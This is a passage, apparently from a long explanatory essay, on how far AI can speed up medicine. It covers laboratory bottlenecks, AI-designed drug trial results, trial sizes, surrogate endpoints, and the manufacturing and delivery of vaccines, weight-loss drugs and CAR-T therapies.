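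McCarty suggests several ways to speed this up. Biologists could shrink the *E. coli* genome so that the cell copies it faster, or switch to *Vibrio natriegens*, a salt-marsh bacterium that doubles every 9.4 minutes. They could also clone DNA without living cells. He thinks such changes could save a day or two per experiment. The United States alone has more than 500,000 life scientists, so even a 10% improvement in a common method would save millions of hours. Faster bacteria would not speed up experiments on human cells or mice, however, which are often the ones that matter most for a drug.

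A "virtual cell", a computer model that accurately predicts what a real cell will do, would help more because it could replace many experiments with calculations. Biologists are still far from having one. They often can't predict whether a plant gene will produce a working protein in *E. coli* without trying it. When researchers deleted the gene for an important protein called Akt1 in mice, about 40% of the animals died as newborns and the rest seemed entirely normal. Training a model to predict such results would take a great many experiments, so in the short run developing a virtual cell adds to the demand for laboratory work.

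The quality of the data matters as much as the quantity. Many methods kill the cell to measure it, so they show its state at one moment but not how it changes. Newer methods keep the cell alive. In Live-seq, for example, researchers draw a tiny amount of fluid from a living cell to see which genes are active.

### DNA and laboratory monkeys

Laboratories also depend on suppliers. The price of making one letter of DNA fell from about $20 in 2000 to $0.10, but McCarty found that it had stopped falling in 2020 and may even have risen. A protein of 1,000 amino acids needs 3,000 letters, so the DNA for one design costs about $300. An AI could design 10,000 such proteins quickly, but the DNA to test them all would cost $3 million. The price of reading DNA fell much faster, with the cost of sequencing a human genome dropping from $100 million in 2001 to $700 in 2021.

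DNA is expensive, but a laboratory with enough money can order as much as it wants. Monkeys are harder to get. Drug companies use them to test the safety of treatments that don't work in mice, and in 2019 about 60% of the monkeys that the United States imported came from China. China stopped exporting them in early 2020, and within about a year the price of a long-tailed macaque more than doubled, to over $10,000. Breeders can't increase the supply quickly, because a macaque takes three to four years to mature and usually has one infant at a time.

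### Laboratories that run themselves

AI systems can now do much of the thinking that precedes an experiment. Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist and Robin, from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, propose hypotheses, plan experiments and analyse the results. One application, according to Chemistry World's *Could AI research assistants speed up scientific discovery?*, is finding new uses for approved drugs. Robin found a candidate treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. According to Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, both systems did in hours the reading, planning and interpretation that would take a team weeks or months. People still carried out Robin's experiments, and the project took about two and a half months.

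In "self-driving" laboratories, AI designs the experiments and robots carry them out. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported one of the largest tests so far. The AI model GPT-5 designed mixtures for making a protein without living cells, Ginkgo's robots tested them, and the model used the results to design the next batch. After six rounds and more than 36,000 mixtures, the cost of the protein was 40% below the previous best. The task suited automation because the robots repeated one simple procedure and could measure the result directly. The companies tested only one protein, and people still had to prepare materials for the robots.

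OpenAI says that self-driving laboratories shorten the cycle of designing, making and testing from months to days. But some of its main examples show AI designing drugs faster rather than robots doing experiments faster. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026), James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University, says that automated laboratories can still do only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder. Automated laboratories can also be extremely expensive.

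Laboratory work is hard to automate partly because a robot would have to detect things that nobody told it to look for. McCarty quotes Sam Rodriques, the head of FutureHouse, whose laboratory spent six months finding out that one project kept failing because a chemical was leaking from a rubber gasket and interfering with a reaction. A robot would have had to detect an oily film in a dish that should not have had one. AI vision has improved a lot since Rodriques wrote this, so the example is weaker evidence now than it was in 2024.

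### More ideas than anyone can test

If AI speeds up ideas more than experiments, untested ideas should pile up. The best evidence on this is a survey of 637 American and British scientists in *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu, Imas, Mateos-Garcia and colleagues, 2026). About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said that over the past two years their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage, such as physical experiments or data collection.

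The scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. Of those who save time, 89% spend more than a tenth of that time checking what the AI produced, and 46% spend more than a quarter. Codreanu told Hall that this varies a lot between fields. A computer can check a mathematical proof against formal rules, but to check a prediction about a protein, somebody has to make the protein and test it in a living system. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) concludes that theoretical fields may therefore speed up first.

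Codreanu and colleagues recruited scientists through online panels, which may attract heavy AI users, and the answers are impressions rather than measurements. A growing backlog can also mean that ideas have become easier to produce while testing continues at the same speed, which is not necessarily a bad sign.

A long list of ideas is useful if AI can also identify which ones are worth testing. Suppose a laboratory can test 100 hypotheses a year and one in 20 is correct, so it makes five discoveries. If AI ranks the hypotheses well enough that one in five of those tested is correct, the same laboratory makes 20 discoveries a year without running its experiments any faster.

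### The record of AI-designed drugs

Better selection should lead to fewer failures in trials. By November 2026, the FDA had not approved any drug that AI discovered or designed. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda. In two Phase III trials, 69 to 71% of patients who took it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13% on a placebo. It completely cleared the skin of 35% of patients, compared with 14% for a rival drug. The FDA should decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

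Whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug is debatable. Nimbus, which discovered it, used machine learning together with physics simulations to assess more than 13,000 compounds, but the drug's target was already well known. Nimbus's head of research doesn't want to call it the first approved AI drug.

Rentosertib is Insilico Medicine's drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Generative AI chose both the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and the molecule itself (Insilico Medicine, 2026). In a 12-week trial of 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres on a placebo. This is promising, but the trial was small and short. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine gave the drug to the first patient in its Phase III trial.

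*Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* reports that discovering the drug took about 18 months instead of the usual four to five years. Phase I began in 2021, and a lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the start of Phase III if all goes well. The clinical period would then last eight or nine years, about as long as for any other drug. On this timetable, AI will have shortened discovery by roughly three years without shortening the clinical trials.

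Other candidates have failed. Exscientia and its partner dropped DSP-1181, an AI-designed drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder, after Phase I, although it seemed safe. Recursion reported that its drug REC-994 had limited effect, and BenevolentAI cut its workforce by 30% after a disappointing trial of its lead drug.

The most widely cited count of successes and failures, by Jayatunga and colleagues, covers compounds from more than 100 AI-focused companies. According to the summary in *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, 21 of 24 compounds (87.5%) succeeded in Phase I and 4 of 10 succeeded in Phase II.

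Estimates of the normal success rate in Phase I range from 40 to 70%, so AI drugs appear to do better there. In Phase II they do about as well as other drugs. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a sensible explanation. Phase I mostly tests the molecule, such as whether it is safe and stays in the body long enough, and AI is good at designing molecules. Phase II tests whether acting on the target helps patients, which depends on the biology of the disease. Bender and colleagues, cited in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, give less weight to the Phase I figure because, they note, most AI drugs work on familiar biology with familiar chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway.

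These numbers are too small to support a strong conclusion. With 4 successes out of 10, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* adds that the companies report many of the results themselves and also decide what to call "AI-discovered".

Suppose the Phase I advantage is real and nothing else changes. If success in that phase rises from 55% to 87.5%, the share of drugs that get from Phase I to approval rises from 7.9% to about 12.6%. That would be worth a lot of money, but seven out of eight drugs that enter Phase I would still fail.

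The record also provides little evidence about today's AI. Nimbus identified zasocitinib in 2020 and rentosertib entered trials in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. If the models of 2026 are far better at choosing targets, Phase II results may not show it until around 2030.

### How many patients a trial needs

A drug with a large effect can be tested on fewer patients, which is the best reason to expect better drugs to speed up trials. Patients differ, so some improve on a placebo and others get worse on a good drug. Averaging over many patients reduces this noise, but only in proportion to the square root of their number. To detect an effect half as large, researchers must halve the noise, which takes four times as many patients.

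A common rule of thumb for comparing two groups is

n = 16 × (σ/δ)²

Here n is the number of patients in each group, δ is the difference the drug makes, and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much results vary between patients. With this many patients, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and a 5% chance of wrongly finding one if the drug does nothing.

A hypothetical trial tests a drug for high blood pressure. The change in blood pressure has a standard deviation of 10 points across patients, the clinics can together recruit 8 patients a month, and each patient takes the drug or a placebo for a year.

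| Extra fall in blood pressure | Patients in both groups | Months to recruit | Months until the last patient finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 points | 512 | 64 | 76 |
| 5 points | 128 | 16 | 28 |
| 10 points | 32 | 4 | 16 |
| 20 points | 8 | 1 | 13 |

A trial of a fairly good drug takes four years less than a trial of a weak one, but a spectacular drug saves only three months over a very good one, because the year of treatment already takes up nearly the whole trial. No regulator would accept a trial of eight people for such a common condition, since it would provide almost no evidence about safety.

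### What a large effect can't shorten

Some diseases take years to cause symptoms. Suppose a drug completely prevents Alzheimer's in people who would otherwise develop symptoms in ten years. For most of that time, the treated and untreated groups would look the same, so researchers relying on symptoms couldn't tell whether the drug works.

The length of a trial that counts rare events is a little more flexible. Researchers testing a drug to prevent fractures need enough fractures to compare the groups, and they can get enough by enrolling more people or following the same people for longer. A trial of 12,000 people over four years gives 48,000 person-years of observation, and so would a trial of 96,000 people over six months. But extra patients can replace follow-up only if the drug acts quickly. A drug that strengthens bone gradually would have done little after six months, so the shorter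 trial might miss a real benefit.

Trials also have to be large enough to detect rare side effects. If a drug harms one patient in 1,000, about 3,000 people have to take it for a 95% chance of seeing even one case. If it harms one in 10,000, about 30,000 people have to take it. The number needed is about 3 divided by the risk, however well the drug works. If 160 people, half of those enrolled, take rentosertib in its Phase III trial, a harm that affects 1% of patients has a one-in-five chance of not appearing at all. Some harms also take years to develop, and a larger trial doesn't make them appear sooner.

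Regulators can accept more uncertainty when a disease is deadly. They can also keep monitoring a drug after approving it, as they already do, so some patients can take it before every safety question is answered. These measures help much less with a drug that healthy people would take for decades to slow ageing.

### Could trials take one year?

After Dwarkesh Patel said in their interview that most trials fail because the drug doesn't work, Amodei speculated that trials would become much faster as AI got better at designing drugs, and might take one year. In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), Ruxandra Teslo, a geneticist who campaigns for faster trials, argues that this confuses a trial's chance of success, which depends on the drug, with its length, which depends on recruitment, regulation and the disease.

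Her main example is osteoporosis, which weakens the bones. Researchers have an unusually good animal model for it, a rat without ovaries, and 83.7% of Phase III osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with about 58% for all diseases. Better prediction has not made these trials fast. They typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion. Only two new drugs for the disease remain in late-stage development.

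This is strong evidence that a high success rate isn't enough, but it doesn't completely refute Amodei. Existing osteoporosis drugs count as successes because they reduce fractures, but a drug that prevented nearly all fractures would need a much smaller trial. Teslo also acknowledges that researchers can stop a trial early if the benefit is overwhelming, though she doubts this will often solve the problem.

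Teslo gives too little weight to failures. Three eight-year attempts in sequence take 24 years, but if AI gets the drug right the first time, patients wait only eight. Amodei's forecast is about how soon cures arrive, so a higher success rate supports it even if Teslo is right about how long trials take.

The Phase III trial of rentosertib will enrol about 320 people at 47 Chinese hospitals and measure how much lung capacity they lose over 52 weeks, according to the financial news site 金融界 (2026). The trial registry lists October 2029 as the expected date for the main results, about 37 months after the first dose. Each patient is followed for only 12 of those months. Recruitment takes up most of the other 25, with each hospital enrolling fewer than seven patients on average.

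Severe asthma is much more common, but recruitment for its trials is also slow. Generate Biomedicines is running two trials, each with 786 people, of an antibody it optimised with AI. The first patient received it in January 2026, and the company expects to finish enrolment in the first half of 2028, with results about six to twelve months later.

So a large part of each trial is spent waiting for patients to enrol, which supports Teslo's view that organisation matters more than the drug. Neither trial needed three years for biological reasons. Enrolment could be faster if AI searched medical records for suitable patients and more hospitals took part. But the lung trial would take slightly more than a year even if all 320 patients enrolled on the first day, and it is only one of the three phases. OpenAI cites an estimate that AI tools could cut the clinical period by more than 20%, which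 would reduce the median from 8.3 years to about 6.6.

### Data that has to grow

Teslo also doubts that AI will soon predict with near certainty which drugs work. AI learns mostly from data on cells and animals, which are often a poor guide to people. To become good enough to make trials unnecessary, it would first need more data from small early trials in patients, and those trials also take time.

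A 2026 article in Transformer, a publication about AI, argues that cancer research lacks the kind of data that made AlphaFold possible. AlphaFold could learn to predict protein shapes because biologists had spent about 50 years measuring them and storing the results in one clean database. Cancer is more than 200 diseases, and most of the data that would explain them doesn't exist yet. A tumour sample shows only some of the tumour's cells at one moment, and a tumour grown in a dish leaves out the rest of the body.

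Robots could collect some of this data, for example by running experiments on hundreds of tissue samples at once. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, told Transformer that robots still struggle with the many small judgements and delicate movements that biological work requires. Better robotic hands, which Tesla also needs for its humanoids, would help. But even an unlimited number of robots could not quickly measure how long a monkey lives on a new drug, because that requires waiting until the monkey dies.

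The argument is convincing for questions about survival and ageing, but weaker for cancer as a whole, because doctors can often see within weeks whether a tumour is shrinking. Hospitals also hold records of millions of past patients, though the chemist Derek Lowe, whom the article quotes, doubts that anyone can clean up all the old medical data. A system far better than people at interpreting messy records might get more from them than he expects.

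### Measuring something sooner

The most promising way to shorten a slow trial is to measure a surrogate endpoint. This is a sign, such as blood pressure or the amount of virus in the blood, that changes earlier and reliably predicts how patients will fare. If bone density predicts fractures well enough, a trial can measure density in everyone instead of waiting for a few people to break a hip, so it needs less time and fewer patients.

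Surrogates also affect which diseases companies work on. In a 2015 study of cancer research cited by Teslo, about 92% of FDA approvals for blood cancers relied on surrogates, compared with about half for solid tumours, and blood cancers attracted 112% more private investment. The study estimated that bringing a treatment to market one year sooner raises investment by 7 to 23%. If AI makes drugs better but trials stay slow, money will probably go to diseases where the effects of treatment can be measured quickly, and research on ageing will fall behind.

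A surrogate can improve while patients get worse. In the 1980s, doctors gave drugs to people with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, because irregular beats predicted death. Two of the drugs did suppress the irregular beats, but when researchers compared them with a placebo, patients on the drugs were more than twice as likely to die. Testing a surrogate properly therefore requires at least one trial that also measures the final outcome.

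AI could help by finding candidate surrogates in the records of old trials. Researchers spent 12 years trying to get bone density accepted as a surrogate in osteoporosis trials. Teslo attributes the delay to scattered data, a lack of funding and a slow, opaque approval process, not to a lack of scientific ability. Each company owned its own data, and none had much reason to pay for a result that its competitors could use for free. AI can analyse the data faster, but only after somebody persuades the companies to share it.

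Better laboratory models could reduce how many drugs fail in people. Small pieces of human tissue grown from stem cells may predict some harms better than animals do, and laboratories can grow many at once without waiting for monkeys to mature. In April 2025 the FDA announced plans to phase out animal tests for antibody drugs in favour of such methods and computer models. The rat model for osteoporosis shows that a good model can be very useful for choosing drugs but does little to shorten the final trial.

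Amodei and Teslo both want regulatory reform, but they have different priorities. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei called for a faster route for drugs that work extremely well and asked regulators not to be too sceptical of them. Teslo would rather increase the number of early trials by copying Australia, where an ethics committee reviews most early trials and the company only has to notify the regulator, which can still inspect or stop them. In the United States, a company usually needs approval from both a local review board and the FDA. People in the industry told Teslo that trials start about twice as quickly in Australia. This evidence is informal, and Phase I takes up a small part of the total time, but faster early trials would also give AI more human data to learn from.

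The two proposals are compatible, and a hypothetical programme shows how much time such changes could save. Suppose a company gets a drug into Phase I in two and a half years, as OpenAI reports Insilico did. Phase I takes six months and Phase II a year, with no gaps between trials. In Phase III, the company recruits everyone in six months, follows each patient for a year and analyses the results in three months. The regulator decides three months later. The whole programme takes six years, at most half the usual time.

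The same programme takes eight to ten years if Phase III has to follow patients for three to five years to count fractures, but seven if the regulator accepts a measurement of bone density after two years.

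## Making new medicines in quantity and getting them to patients

A late-stage clinical trial usually needs enough of a drug for a few hundred or a few thousand people, and a small plant can supply that. A cure for a common disease may have to reach tens of millions. The manufacturer then needs larger plants and has to convince regulators that each one makes the same product the trial patients took. Somebody also has to ship the drug to clinics, pay for it and give it to patients.

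Bown and Bollyky (2021), in *How COVID-19 vaccine supply chains emerged in the midst of a pandemic*, divide the work on a vaccine into five steps. The first two are research and clinical trials. The third is producing the active ingredient and mixing it into a finished liquid, the fourth is filling vials with the liquid, and the fifth is distributing the vials. Different companies often do different steps. The last three steps can add weeks to years after approval, depending mostly on the type of medicine.

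### Four kinds of treatment

Chemists make the active ingredient in most pills by reacting simpler chemicals in tanks, and machines press it into tablets. Antibodies and other large proteins are too complex to make this way, so companies insert the gene for the protein into living cells, often ones derived from the ovary of a Chinese hamster. The cells produce the protein as they grow for about two weeks in a bioreactor, a tank with controlled temperature and oxygen, and the company then purifies it.

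Making an mRNA vaccine starts with a DNA template, which enzymes copy into mRNA, a molecule that carries the instructions for a protein. A mixer then encloses the mRNA in tiny droplets of fat called lipid nanoparticles. CAR-T cell therapy, mainly a treatment for blood cancers, uses the patient's own immune cells. Technicians add a gene that helps the cells recognise the cancer. They then multiply the cells and send them back for infusion into the patient.

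The costs and times in this table are rough, because plants differ greatly in size.

| Treatment | Key inputs | Special equipment | Cost of a large new plant | Time to build and approve it | Usual limit on output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical pills | Chemicals, solvents | Reaction tanks, tablet presses | $100 million to $1 billion | 3 to 4 years, less in an existing plant | Occasionally one ingredient |
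| Proteins from cells | Cells, nutrients, filters, purification materials | Bioreactors, sterile filling lines | $1 to 3 billion | 4 to 5 years | Bioreactors or filling lines |
| mRNA vaccines | DNA template, enzymes, special lipids | Precise mixers, deep freezers | $100 to 500 million | 2 to 3 years, or 6 months for one conversion | Lipids, filters, filling lines |
| CAR-T | The patient's cells, a modified virus | Clean rooms with a separate run for each patient | $200 to 500 million | About 3 years | Production slots, virus, trained staff |

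Fujifilm announced a $2 billion plant for making protein drugs in Holly Springs, North Carolina, in March 2021 and opened it in September 2025, four and a half years later. Companies spend part of the time for any such plant proving that it works. They make several full-size batches in a row and test them, and inspectors check the building, the records and the staff's methods.

The type of medicine matters a great deal, as a rough calculation for the Alzheimer's antibody lecanemab shows. A 70-kilogram patient starting the drug receives 700 milligrams every two weeks, or about 18 grams a year. At that dose, 10 million patients would need 182 tonnes a year. If a 20,000-litre bioreactor yields 5 grams per litre, purification keeps 70% of it, and each bioreactor completes 20 runs a year, then each makes 1.4 tonnes a year. A plant with eight of them, like Fujifilm's, would make about 11 tonnes,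 so supplying those patients would take about 16 such plants. At $2 billion each, the plants would cost $32 billion, a small fraction of what the largest cloud companies are spending on AI this year, but they would take more than four years to build.

A daily 100-milligram pill for the same patients would need 365 tonnes of the drug a year. Chemical companies already make more than 100,000 tonnes of paracetamol a year, so tonnage alone would hardly be a problem.

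In a 2025 episode of the podcast *Hard Drugs* with Dattani on whether AI will cure all diseases, Jacob Trefethen, who funds medical research at a foundation, says he considers making chemical pills a solved problem, since the active ingredient may cost only pennies. Antibodies have had 50 years of improvement, but he says manufacturers still can't make them for less than $10 a gram. He thinks this is why West African children don't receive a preventive malaria antibody before each rainy season. Children in a trial in Mali received up to 300 milligrams, so even at $10 a gram the largest dose would cost $3, before vials, refrigeration and nurses. Preventive malaria pills cost only a few dollars a season, including delivery.

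### COVID-19 vaccines and the decision to build early

China shared the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus in early January 2020, and by 24 February Moderna was shipping its vaccine for a Phase I trial. Regulators in Britain and the United States authorised the first vaccines that December. According to Bown and Bollyky, nobody had previously completed the clinical development of a new vaccine in less than four years.

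Manufacturers could deliver doses immediately because they had started preparing their plants before they knew whether the vaccines worked. Pfizer, working with the German company BioNTech, committed up to $2 billion before it had clinical results. The American government's Operation Warp Speed provided more than $1 billion each for six vaccines, mostly from July 2020, months before the first Phase III results in November. Some of this money paid for doses in advance, which gave companies a buyer as well as funds for equipment.

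Existing plants saved even more time. BioNTech agreed to buy a working factory in Marburg from Novartis in September 2020, converted it to mRNA, and had European approval to supply vaccine from it by late March 2021. The site came with clean rooms and about 300 experienced staff, which made it much more useful than an empty building. *Advancing development of medical countermeasures* stresses that a plant kept ready for a pandemic needs trained staff, inspected processes and regular production as well as space and equipment.

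Building early also meant paying for failures. The United States spent more than $3 billion on vaccines that its regulator had not approved by July 2021, though one of them, Novavax's, won American authorisation a year later. The German company CureVac lined up seven plants to make its mRNA and expected to produce 300 million doses by the end of 2021, but in June its vaccine turned out to be only 47% effective. Just weeks earlier, American officials had helped CureVac obtain scarce supplies, some of which went to a vaccine that nobody would use.

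Manufacturing problems could delay even proven vaccines. At a Baltimore plant where the contractor Emergent BioSolutions made both the AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson vaccines, material from one contaminated the other. The contamination ruined 15 million doses at first count and tens of millions more later. The plant stopped producing the Johnson & Johnson vaccine until the end of July 2021. A South African company that was filling vials with vaccine from Baltimore had to destroy contaminated doses and wait for replacements from Europe.

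### The parts a vaccine needs

Pfizer counted 280 components in its vaccine, from 86 sites in 19 countries. *Expanding global vaccine manufacturing capacity* describes one production route for Moderna's vaccine that also crossed borders, with mRNA from Switzerland, lipid nanoparticles from Colorado and vials filled in Indiana.

People interviewed for *Resilience in the Vaccine Supply Chain* called material shortages the most acute problem in expanding vaccine production. The missing items were often ordinary. *Mapping the Swiss Vaccine Supply Chain* lists shortages of the raw material for glass vials, syringes and specialised filters, and of the lipids that enclose the mRNA. Some materials are hard to replace because, as *Unpacking the mRNA Supply Chain* explains, manufacturers may tailor the lipid nanoparticles to one vaccine.

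The American government tried to prevent such shortages by paying suppliers to expand, but it seems to have misjudged where they would occur. By the end of June 2021 it had awarded about $520 million for glass, syringes and needles, not counting a large loan for prefilled injectors. It had awarded only $44 million for bioreactors, mixer bags, cell materials and filters, and it awarded the filter money in April 2021, after vaccine companies had complained about equipment shortages. The sums don't prove a mistake, since some industries are cheaper to expand than others. But an AI with every plant's parts list might well have spotted the problem in 2020.

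Priority orders helped some manufacturers at the expense of others. Under the US Defense Production Act, vaccine makers with government contracts could go to the front of their suppliers' queues. One filling plant in Indiana had to give up production of Tepezza, a drug for thyroid eye disease, to make room for vaccines. Indian manufacturers accused the United States of banning exports of supplies. Trade data suggest otherwise, because one of them, Biological E., imported more from American suppliers between October 2020 and March 2021 than in the previous six months, though it may have wanted much more than it got. Bown and Bollyky point out that the secrecy around priority orders made the accusation impossible to refute.

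### From the first doses to the poorest countries

Production eventually grew quickly. Pfizer cut the average time it needed to start a batch and have vials ready from about 110 days to 60, and made 3 billion doses in 2021. *Outlook of pandemic preparedness in a post-COVID-19 world* cites industry estimates that worldwide vaccine capacity would reach 12.5 billion doses by the end of 2021 and 20 billion a year later. Giving everyone in the world two doses would have required about 16 billion.

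Rich countries received most of the early doses. Bown (2023) notes that most countries had no local vaccine plant and depended on imports. According to *Balancing Innovation and Equity*, 104 countries banned or limited exports of vaccines or important raw materials for them. India's restrictions were especially damaging because COVAX, the programme that bought vaccines for poorer countries, relied heavily on the Serum Institute of India. COVAX had hoped to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021, but did not deliver its billionth until mid-January 2022. By then more than half of the world's people had received at least one dose, compared with about one in ten in low-income countries.

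By then, making more vaccine was no longer enough. Poorer countries turned down more than 100 million donated doses in December 2021 alone, mostly because the doses would soon expire, and some countries lacked refrigerators. Pfizer's *Expanding COVID-19 Manufacturing Efforts to Increase Global Vaccine Access* reports deliveries to 166 countries and territories by the end of the year, but delivered doses still have to be given to people. Demand also fell. Aspen, the South African company that had filled vials for Johnson & Johnson, won a licence to sell the vaccine under its own brand in Africa but then received no orders.

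The COVID-19 vaccines are close to the best case for how quickly a new medicine can reach patients. Researchers had already worked on mRNA for decades, the virus was common enough for quick trials, and governments were willing to pay for factories that might prove useless. A company with a treatment for a less urgent disease would have to take more of that financial risk itself.

### Weight-loss injections and pills

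Wegovy, a weight-loss drug from the Danish company Novo Nordisk, won American approval in June 2021. Its active ingredient, semaglutide, imitates GLP-1, a gut hormone that reduces appetite. Novo Nordisk makes semaglutide using yeast and sells the drug as a weekly injection. Demand immediately exceeded what the company had planned for, and in December 2021 Novo Nordisk announced that a contractor filling its syringes had stopped deliveries because of quality problems.

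The FDA had semaglutide on its shortage list from 2022 until February 2025. Supply took 44 months from Wegovy's approval to catch up with demand, even though the drug was very profitable and had completed its trials. In May 2023 Novo Nordisk began limiting starter doses in the United States so that existing patients could continue their treatment. The shortage of tirzepatide, a competing injection from Eli Lilly, ended in late 2024.

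Novo Nordisk and Eli Lilly both spent heavily on expansion. Novo Nordisk's parent company bought the contract manufacturer Catalent for $16.5 billion, and Novo Nordisk paid its parent $11 billion for three of Catalent's filling plants. Buying plants was faster than building them, but it added little to the world's total capacity, and Catalent's other customers worried about losing their production slots. Novo Nordisk also began building a $4.1 billion filling plant in North Carolina in 2024, which it planned to complete in stages between 2027 and 2029. Eli Lilly committed more than $50 billion to American plants between 2020 and early 2025.

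The shortage ended before the largest of these plants opened. The companies had started other expansions earlier, and in August 2024 Lilly also reduced its need for injection pens, which had been a bottleneck, by starting to sell some doses in vials that patients use with an ordinary syringe.

The FDA approved a Wegovy pill in December 2025, and it went on sale in January 2026. The pill doesn't require pens or sterile filling, but it requires far more semaglutide, the active ingredient, because only a tiny fraction gets from the stomach into the blood. The full dose is 25 milligrams a day, or 175 a week, compared with 2.4 a week for the usual full dose by injection, so each patient on the pill uses about 73 times as much semaglutide.

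Orforglipron, a pill that Lilly launched in 2026, acts on the same target but is a small molecule, so Lilly can make it without yeast or bioreactors. Lilly also started production early. By the beginning of 2025 it held more than $500 million of stock made before approval, mostly orforglipron, although the drug's first Phase III results did not arrive until April. Much of that stock would have been worthless if the trials had failed.

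The weight-loss market also shows why manufacturers fear building too much capacity. In September 2025, seven months after the shortage of its weight-loss drug ended, Novo Nordisk announced 9,000 job cuts as growth slowed and Lilly gained market share.

### One production run for each patient

A company that doubles the size of its bioreactor gets twice as much antibody from one run, with little extra work. CAR-T production can't be scaled up this way because each run treats one person. Suppose a workstation takes 11 days per patient, including cleaning. It can supply 33 patients a year, so treating 10,000 patients would require about 300 workstations and enough staff to run 10,000 separate sets of safety tests.

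Patients can wait far longer for a production slot than it takes to make their cells. In 2024 the American company Kite reported a median of 14 days from collecting a patient's cells to releasing the finished treatment. Kourelis and colleagues surveyed American hospitals after the first CAR-T treatment for multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, became available in 2021. The median hospital had 20 patients on its waiting list, and patients typically waited about six months before doctors could collect their cells. Roughly a quarter died or entered hospice care without receiving the treatment.

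Part of the problem was a shortage of the modified virus that delivers the new gene. Manufacturers have since expanded. Sales of Carvykti, a second myeloma treatment, rose from $133 million in 2022 to $963 million in 2024, which suggests that about seven times as many patients were treated. Kite's new plant in Maryland took three years from announcement to approval, so the extra capacity came too late for many people on those first waiting lists.

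Hospitals can be a bottleneck too. Patients need chemotherapy before the infusion and close monitoring afterwards, because the treatment can cause dangerous inflammation. In June 2025, after years of safety data, the FDA cut the time that patients must stay near the treatment centre from four weeks to two. This makes treatment easier for people who live far away, but it doesn't free any production slots.

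Some gene therapies take longer still. Casgevy, which treats sickle cell disease by editing a patient's own blood stem cells, can take up to six months to make and test. Therapies that edit cells inside the body could avoid the need to process each patient's cells in a lab. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia gave a baby with a rare liver disease a gene-editing treatment designed for him alone. Researchers and several companies had developed and made it in about six months. It used mRNA in lipid nanoparticles, so it was made in a similar way to an mRNA vaccine. Several companies are now testing injections that turn immune cells into CAR-T cells without removing them from the body. If these work, one large batch could treat thousands of patients.

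### When to build the plant

A hypothetical example shows how a company can save time by starting to build a plant before trial results are in. Suppose a company invents a protein that cures a common disease. Discovery and animal tests take 36 months, Phase I takes 12, Phase II 18, Phase III 30 and the regulator's review 10, so approval comes after 106 months. A plant large enough to supply everyone who needs the drug takes 48 months to build and approve. It costs $1.5 billion, spent evenly over that time. If the drug fails, the company stops building and recovers nothing.

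| Construction starts | Large supply begins | Months saved | Lost on the plant if Phase II fails | Lost on the plant if Phase III fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After approval | Month 154 | 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| At the start of Phase III | Month 114 | 40 | Nothing | $0.94 billion |
| At the start of Phase II | Month 106 | 48 | $0.56 billion | $1.5 billion |

Starting to build the plant at Phase III gains most of the available time. Starting earlier saves only eight more months, because the plant is then finished before the drug is approved. It also exposes the company to another stage at which many drugs fail.

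At the usual Phase III success rate of 58%, a company that starts building the plant at Phase III has a 42% chance of losing $940 million, an average loss of about $390 million. If AI raised the success rate to the 84% typical of osteoporosis drugs, the average loss would fall to about $150 million. Better drug design could therefore make a drug available sooner even if it didn't shorten the trials, because companies would be more willing to build early.

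The first row is pessimistic because companies with a promising drug usually prepare for larger production before approval, as Lilly did, and a trial plant can supply some patients in the meantime. The loss would also be smaller if another drug could use the half-finished plant.

Faster trials would make it harder to choose when to start building a plant. In the six-year programme described earlier, a drug enters Phase I after 30 months and wins approval after 72. If the plant took 48 months to build and approve, the company would have to start it in month 24 to have it ready when the drug was approved. At that point nobody would have taken the drug, and it would still be very likely to fail. If the company waited until Phase III began in month 48, the plant would be ready two years after the drug's approval. If robots could halve the plant's construction and approval time to 24 months, the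 company could start building at the beginning of Phase III and have the plant ready on the day the drug was approved.

### Obstacles beyond the laboratory

Dattani and Trefethen follow a treatment from the first idea to the patient and see a smaller role for AI in the later stages. The table summarises the obstacles they discuss.

| Obstacle | How AI might help | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the disease | Spotting patterns, finding new uses for old drugs | Collecting missing data |
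| Poor animal and cell models | Simulating cells | Experiments to check the simulations |
| Proof that a drug works in people | Finding patients, designing trials | Waiting for results |
| Early signs of benefit | Finding candidates in old data | Proving that they predict health |
| Safety | Flagging side effects, modelling the liver | Rare and slow harms |
| Manufacturing | Improving some processes | Plants and practical experience |
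| Delivery | Matching patients to treatments | Clinics and trained staff |
| Incentives | Suggesting better ways to pay for research | Somebody willing to pay |
| Trust | Giving people better information | Uncertain, and could get worse |
| Ambition | Recommending what to do | Political will and money |

Trefethen distinguishes a high price from a high cost. A patented pill may be expensive only because the company charges a lot, so its price can fall sharply when competitors start making it. A treatment that needs a specialist and a machine at every visit is expensive even if nobody makes a profit. He puts the cost of an MRI scan at about $1,000 and a PET scan at $5,000. If a cure requires either scan just to find the right patients, it will be expensive to provide even if the drug is cheap to make.

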